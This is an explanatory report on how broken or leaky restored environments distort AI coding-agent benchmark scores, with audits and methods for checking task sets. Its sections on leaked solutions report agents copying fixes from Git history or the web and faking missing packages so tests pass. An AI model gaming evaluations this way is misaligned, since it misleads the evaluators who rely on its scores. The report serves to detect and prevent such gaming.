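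A live system is harder to keep identical between runs than a recording. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* uses saved snapshots of incidents, and the agent has to name the components responsible. In late November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score, 56.2%. Clark and colleagues object that a snapshot can't test the skills that matter here, such as trying something and watching how the system responds. A good snapshot may still be enough for an old task that consisted only of finding the cause.

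Evaluators can reduce the variation in live systems by checking the starting point. Before injecting a fault, Wang and colleagues reinstall the application and confirm that it is healthy. Afterwards they check that the intended fault has appeared, and if it hasn't, they adjust the settings and start again from a clean installation.

### Recreating the stalled training job

None of the applications in AIOpsLab, SREGym or Incident-Arena trains a model. Their clusters can also be very small, as in Incident-Arena, which runs each cluster on a single rented machine with eight virtual processors, 32 GB of memory and no GPU. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) states that several established fault-injection methods work only in software and do not model how a fault spreads between the hardware, its built-in software and the programs that manage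 the cluster.

The method could still recreate much of the data-loader incident. PyTorch can run several ranks as ordinary processes on one machine, without GPUs. An evaluator could start four ranks, install the storage library with the new error, and make one read on the third rank slow enough to raise that error. The job would hang within minutes in the same way as the original, and an AI system could collect real call stacks, change the code and run the job again.

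The evaluator has to make the read slow and let the old code fail on its own. Killing the background thread directly would produce the same hang, but there would be no defect to repair. Clark and colleagues make the same criticism of tests that inject only symptoms.

With four ranks, the stuck process is easy to find. The engineer had 256 ranks and a misleading timeout at rank 17, and she first had to rule out the network. The evaluator could run more processes and add a harmless network disturbance, as SREGym does, but would then be choosing how difficult the investigation should be. The small version can show whether an AI system is able to find and fix this defect in a running job, but not how long the system would have needed on the night of the incident.

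## Comparisons and audits: how a faulty environment changes difficulty

A fault in a restored environment can make a task harder, make it easier or change what it tests. A large set of restored tasks will usually contain several of these faults, and their effects on the score can partly cancel out.

| Fault | Effect on the task |
|---|---|
| A missing tool, file or permission | Harder, or impossible |
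| Too little time or memory | Harder, or impossible |
| A solution left where the AI system can find it | Easier for systems that look for it |
| A test that originally failed by accident | Solved without any work |
| A substitute for the original logs, data or services | May require a different skill |

### What broken tasks do to a score

Suppose that a share *u* of the tasks can't be solved in the restored environment and a share *e* passes with an empty patch. An AI system gets nothing for the unsolvable tasks and full marks for those that need no work. If it solves the others at its true rate *p*, then

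measured score = *e* + (1 − *u* − *e*)*p*

With *u* = 0.15 and *e* = 0.10, three AI systems of different ability would get these scores:

| True rate | Measured score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 60% | 55% |
| 90% | 77.5% |

The faulty environment raises the weak system's score and lowers the scores of the strong ones. The two errors cancel out at a true success rate of *e*/(*u* + *e*), which is 40% here. No system can score above 85%. Every difference between systems shrinks by a quarter, so an evaluator needs roughly 1.8 times as many tasks to detect it.

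An evaluator who knows *u* and *e* can reverse the formula. A measured score of 55% gives (0.55 − 0.10)/0.75 = 60%. But *u* is hard to measure, and an evaluator who believed it was 0.05 would get 53%. The formula also assumes that the broken tasks would be as difficult as the rest if they worked. Tasks that need a lot of infrastructure probably break more often and are harder even when they work.

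The share *e* can be large. *τ*-bench tests AI agents on customer service, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that did nothing would score 38% on its airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. In some airline tasks, customers ask for refunds they aren't entitled to, and the grader only checks that the database is unchanged. The fault is in the grading rather than in a restoration, but the arithmetic is the same. An agent that could do half of the other airline tasks would score 69%.

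### Leaving out the tasks that are hard to restore

Removing unsolvable tasks from an evaluation changes the mix of work. Suppose a company has 100 past work items. Thirty depend heavily on infrastructure, and an AI system would solve 30% of them. The other 70 need little infrastructure, and the system would solve 80% of those. It would score (9 + 56)/100 = 65% on the full set.

If the evaluator can't restore 20 of the 30 infrastructure-heavy items, the system solves 3 + 56 = 59 of the remaining 80, or about 74%. The AI system hasn't changed, and the remaining tasks may all work perfectly.

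An evaluator who recorded the original mix of tasks can give the ten surviving heavy tasks the weight of all 30, which brings the estimate back to 65%. That estimate is fragile because one more success among the ten would raise it by three points. The ten may also be the simplest of the 30. Without assumptions about the missing tasks, the evaluator knows only that the system would have solved between 59 and 79 of the original 100.

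### Missing tools and tight limits

Meta's comparison of a basic harness with a richer one gives some idea of how a shortage of tools affects an AI system's work. With Claude Opus 4.6, the basic harness used 68% of its tool calls to read and search files, while the richer one used 40% for this and used more of its calls to plan and to check its changes. Jha and colleagues attribute part of the basic harness's lower score to its weak search tools, which led to long searches.

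The developers' notes raised the basic harness's solve rate by 6.4 points. They led the agent to internal tools that it didn't otherwise use, such as test runners for particular parts of the code. The number of sessions in which it ran out of steps also fell from seven to four, but the runs took about 32% longer. On the richer harness, the same notes didn't help and could slightly lower the score.

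How much harder a missing tool makes a task therefore depends on what else is available. If an evaluator can't restore Meta's code search, good notes in the old repository might partly make up for it.

Tools seem to matter less on public projects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 642 tasks with three harnesses. One harness had only a command line, and the other two also had tools for reading, searching and editing files. Scores with the best and worst harness differed by less than two points for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but by 7.5 points for Inkling. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) found differences of 0 to 8 points for two other models on 50 command-line tasks.

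A model can search a small public repository with ordinary commands, which is much harder in a monorepo. This may partly explain why the richer harness helped consistently at Meta. A company can't use either set of results to predict how much harder its own missing tools would make the tasks.

Limits on time and memory can have a larger effect. When Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) removed both limits from Terminal-Bench 2 in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, scores generally rose by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that had repeatedly timed out. Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 73.9% to 83.1%, but the weaker Haiku 4.5 only from 41.6% to 43.4%. The formula predicts this pattern, because an unsolvable task lowers a system's score more if the system would otherwise have solved it.

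When several tasks ran on one machine, they shared its network connection, so packages downloaded more slowly and the agent had less time left to work. An evaluator who restores an old task with its original time limit can therefore make it harder by running too many copies at once.

### Tests that fail by accident

The first version of Meta's pipeline ran each candidate test only once on the old code, so infrastructure failures led it to label some tests fail-to-pass even though an empty patch could satisfy them.

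One false test does little harm if the task also has a genuine one, because the AI system must still pass the genuine test. But the median task in Meta's benchmark has only one fail-to-pass test, and if that test is false, the AI system can pass the task without doing any work.

Even rare infrastructure failures can create many such tasks, because most changes have no genuine fail-to-pass test. In an invented set of 1,000 changes, 200 have a genuine test. Each of the other 800 has ten unrelated candidate tests, and each test has a 1% chance of failing by accident on the old code. At least one of the ten fails with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. About 76 changes without a genuine test therefore enter the benchmark alongside the 200 real tasks, and *e* is about 28%.

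Running every test several times would catch most of these but would take too long at Meta, so Jha and colleagues now remove unrelated tests before running any. In the invented example, a filter that removed nine out of ten unrelated tests would leave about eight false tasks.

### Solutions left in the environment

At Databricks, a few early scores looked suspiciously high. Gaba and colleagues read the records of those runs and found that the correct change was still in the Git history of the agent's working copy. Every task came from a merged commit, so an agent with a command line could find the solution by searching the later commits. The team now disconnects the working copy from the repository during each run.

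SWE-bench had the same leak. Its maintainers had written code to remove later history and thought it was enough. In comments on Hacker News, members of the team called the leak "a classic bug" and said it had gone unnoticed partly because only recent models seemed to use it. The team has since removed the later history from its images, but anyone who downloaded them earlier may still have the solutions. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that this happened to Cursor, which makes the AI coding tool of the same name.

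Two experiments removed the later commits and branches from tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark whose public part has 731 longer tasks from 11 projects. Gupta and colleagues made only this change, and scores fell by up to 6.9 points. Jain also blocked most internet access. Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

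An earlier audit prompted this experiment. An AI auditor read all 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts in the open environment and found that the model had looked up the published fix on the web in 57% of them and searched the Git history for it in 9%. Private code isn't on the public web, but an internal tool that displays finished diffs could leak solutions in the same way.

Counting every copied solution as a failure can underestimate a model, because it might have solved some of those tasks without copying. Dan and colleagues describe a model that copied the reference solution from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them.

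Leaks can also put AI systems in the wrong order. Unsolvable tasks and empty passes compress the differences between systems but keep the ranking, as long as they affect every system equally. Leaks help only the systems that look for solutions, as two of Jain's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, a version with several programming languages, show:

| Model | Open environment | History and most of the web closed |
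|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, highest effort | 76.3% | 76.1% |

An image that is too new can give a hint without containing the solution. One of these tasks is a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The container included a prebuilt copy of jq from after the fix, so the bug didn't appear when an agent tried to reproduce it with that copy. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug, so it searched for the fix. An honest agent without internet access would have been worse off, because it might have doubted a correct bug report.

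Cursor now gives the agent a repository with one commit and restores the real history only for grading. It blocks network access except to a list of package servers. Dan and colleagues allow a connection only to the model while the agent works.

With the network closed, agents on a few tasks couldn't download a package that was missing from the image, so they made a fake one inside the container. The fake was outside the files they submitted, but the original harness ran the tests in the same container, so their solutions passed. Dan and colleagues now apply each agent's changes to a fresh copy of the image and run the tests there, where these solutions fail. The evaluator still has to add the missing package to the image, or the task may remain unsolvable.

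### Environment faults compared with faults in prompts and tests

A low score on an old task may come from faults unrelated to the restoration. OpenAI has audited two benchmarks made from public pull requests, and most of the faults it reports would remain in a perfect copy of the original environment.

For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI selected the 138 of 500 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

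- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the implementation that the description did not specify.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked extra features that the description did not mention. For example, a pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three problems, but the task describes only one of them.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI mentions environment faults only for the original SWE-bench, where some tests could fail because of the operating system or the Python version. Reviewers tried to remove such tasks when creating the Verified set in 2024.

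The audit of SWE-Bench Pro had a similar result. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks out of 731 (27.4%), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates the true share at about 30%. The four main faults were overly strict tests, incomplete prompts and misleading prompts, which mostly make a task harder, and tests that missed part of the work, which make it easier.

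Dan and colleagues reviewed the same 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them. At first sight, their count contradicts OpenAI's, because more than half of the faults are in a category called "verifier or environment":

| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the prompt doesn't mention | 119 | 22 |
| Prompt contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Prompt gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
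| Tests miss part of the work | 1 | 33 |
| Verifier or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Most of that category concerns the scripts that run the tests and read their results. In 223 of the 247 tasks, the team changed only those scripts. Another 16 tasks required a whole test file to pass, so a correct solution could be rejected because of an unrelated failure. In five, the prompt left out a necessary fact about the environment, such as the lack of a network. The container itself prevented grading in only the last three. One of these containers lacked SoftHSM, a program that imitates a security device, so the test program skipped the required test and the grader counted that as a failure.

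Some environment problems affected many tasks at once and don't appear in the table. For projects written in Go, the grader ran every test in the repository, which caused timeouts and memory crashes. Running only the tests for the relevant parts of the repository fixed this for 253 tasks.

One task from vuls, a security scanner, had a fault that better restoration could not fix. Agents had to list the applications on a Mac, and the hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the prompt led agents to return "Sample.app". No system solved the task until the team added an instruction to remove the ending, after which all five systems they tried succeeded.

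The formula gives a rough check on these audits. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 scored 79.5% on the old SWE-Bench Pro and 99.4% on the repaired version. If the model could do nearly all the work and no task passed by accident, about 20% of the old tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's two reviews imply 23% to 25% after subtracting the tasks whose main fault was weak tests. The agreement may be partly luck, because the harnesses differed and the old containers leaked solutions.

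The same check fails for SWE-bench Verified. If the 82 faulty tasks were unsolvable, no model could score above 83.6%, but Opus 5 scored 96.6%, so it must have solved most of them. One likely reason is that models remember the public fixes from training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In its reasoning for one task, the model mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required, which it remembered from the release notes of the web framework Django.

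These audits probably underestimate how often the environment would be at fault inside a company. The benchmarks use public projects whose tests run in one container, and their creators had already discarded tasks that didn't run. OpenAI withdrew OpenAI-Proof Q&A because of unsolvable problems, which suggests that other tasks drawn from internal work may be faulty too, although OpenAI did not reveal the causes.

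### When a substitute tests a different skill

Replacing part of the environment can change which AI system does best, even if every task is solvable. Suppose that repairing a stalled training job requires finding the cause and then changing the code. Hypothetical system A finds the cause in 70% of cases and, once the cause is known, can write the repair 80% of the time. Hypothetical system B finds the cause in only 40% of cases but can write the repair for 95% of known causes.

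| Version of the task | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose and repair, as in the original | 56% | 38% |
| Repair only, because the prompt names the cause | 80% | 95% |
| Diagnose only, because the restored job can't run | 70% | 40% |

If the company relied on the repair-only version, it would choose the wrong system for real incidents. The scores from that version contain no information about diagnosis, so the evaluator can't correct them with *u* and *e* and would need to test diagnosis separately.

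A missing tool can have a similar effect. Meta's basic harness lacks good code search, which gives a model that searches well a larger advantage than it would otherwise have.

### Why human completion times do not carry over

Evaluators often describe a task's difficulty by how long it took a person. If engineers took eight hours in the original environment, an AI system that completes the same task in a restored environment has not necessarily done the equivalent of a full day's work.

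Suppose the engineer with the stalled job spent eight hours on it: one hour checking the network, six hours waiting for the job to hang again, 40 minutes reading the call stacks and the chat thread, and 20 minutes making the fix. An AI system that receives the saved call stacks does not have to wait, so calling this an eight-hour task would exaggerate the system's ability.

A faulty environment can also make a task harder than it originally was. The engineer knew the data loader and could ask colleagues about the storage library. Without that knowledge or a working code search, a good engineer might need a whole day to find what took her 40 minutes.

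METR (2025), a research organisation that measures AI abilities, tried to give agents and the projects' maintainers similar starting positions. It built a working environment for each task from the code before the original pull request, so that agents, like maintainers, didn't have to install dependencies. It was still concerned that the written issues might not contain enough context. A container image doesn't supply this context, much of which maintainers know from memory.

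To get a comparable time, the evaluator has to measure people in the restored environment, with the same request and tools as the AI system. The average must include people who give up, or it will be too low. Several people should attempt each task if possible, because their experience with the code will vary.

### How to check a restored task set

Running the empty patch measures *e* directly, so the evaluator can repair or remove the tasks that pass. Running the reference solution gives only a minimum for *u*, because a reference solution can match its test even when AI systems can't solve the task from the prompt, as happened with the vuls task. On the 642 tasks remaining in SWE-Bench Pro V2, every reference solution passes and every empty patch fails. An evaluator should repeat both runs under the same machine load as the real test, because many timeouts and memory crashes appear only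 under that load.

Each run should also start from the same state. The checker in *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of office-style tasks, builds each environment twice from scratch and compares the files, calendars, notes and email. The comparison finds set-up steps that depend on chance or the current time. It can't show that either copy matches the original, so an evaluator should compare one copy with any surviving logs or package lists from that time.

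A person who doesn't know the solution should then attempt the task. Dan and colleagues did this for every prompt they rewrote after a confirmed complaint from their audits. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new prompt, and the team kept the prompt only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In all, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review. For a restored work item, this engineer should also use only the tools in the restored environment, so that the attempt can reveal broken tools as well as problems with the prompt.

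An AI system can do a cheaper version of this check. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) improves its tests with a "blind solver" that doesn't see the answer, and with deliberately faulty solutions that good tests should reject. If the blind solver succeeds without finding a leaked answer, the task is solvable. If it fails, the task may be broken or just difficult, and a person still has to find out which.

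A company can estimate the effect of missing tools by running an AI system on recent tasks for which everything is still available, once with all the tools and once without those the old environment lacks. Meta's results suggest removing tools together as well as one at a time, because one tool may substitute for another.

Such trials need many tasks. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, an AI system solves ten only with the full tools and four only without them. The difference is 6 points, with a standard error of 3.7, so chance could explain it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that a single-run score on SWE-bench Verified could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Running each task several times reduces the error from this variation.

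To detect leaked solutions, an evaluator can compare submissions with the reference solutions. A SWE-bench (2025) blog post describes a program that ignores comments and checks whether a submission contains every part of the original change word for word. On SWE-bench Verified, 6.7% of submitted solutions typically matched, since short fixes often have only one natural form. The SWE-bench team decided to question any submitter whose match rate was above 20%. The program misses a copied solution if the AI system changes a variable name, so the evaluator should also read the records of surprising successes, as Databricks did.

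Finally, the evaluator should publish how many tasks were left out and why. Epoch AI states on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it uses the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure, so a reader can calculate that the missing 16 could change a score by at most 3.2 points. Terminal-Bench gives reasons for each of the eight tasks it removed from version 4.0: two had become too easy, two had public solutions, two were refused by models, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems.

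Evaluators also need a fixed rule for scoring runs that fail because of the infrastructure. Gupta and colleagues count them as failures. This stops an evaluator from improving a score by dropping inconvenient runs, but it also lowers the AI system's score for faults it didn't cause. If a system solves 60 of 100 tasks and the infrastructure fails on eight others, its score is 60% under this rule and 65% if those eight are left out. Publishing both figures shows readers how much the choice of rule changes the score.

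Repairs to a task set can invalidate old scores. Terminal-Bench uses its version numbers to show what evaluators have to repeat. If the prompt, tools or resources change, they must run the AI systems again. If only the grading changes, they can regrade the saved results. If only the documentation is corrected, they can keep the old scores.
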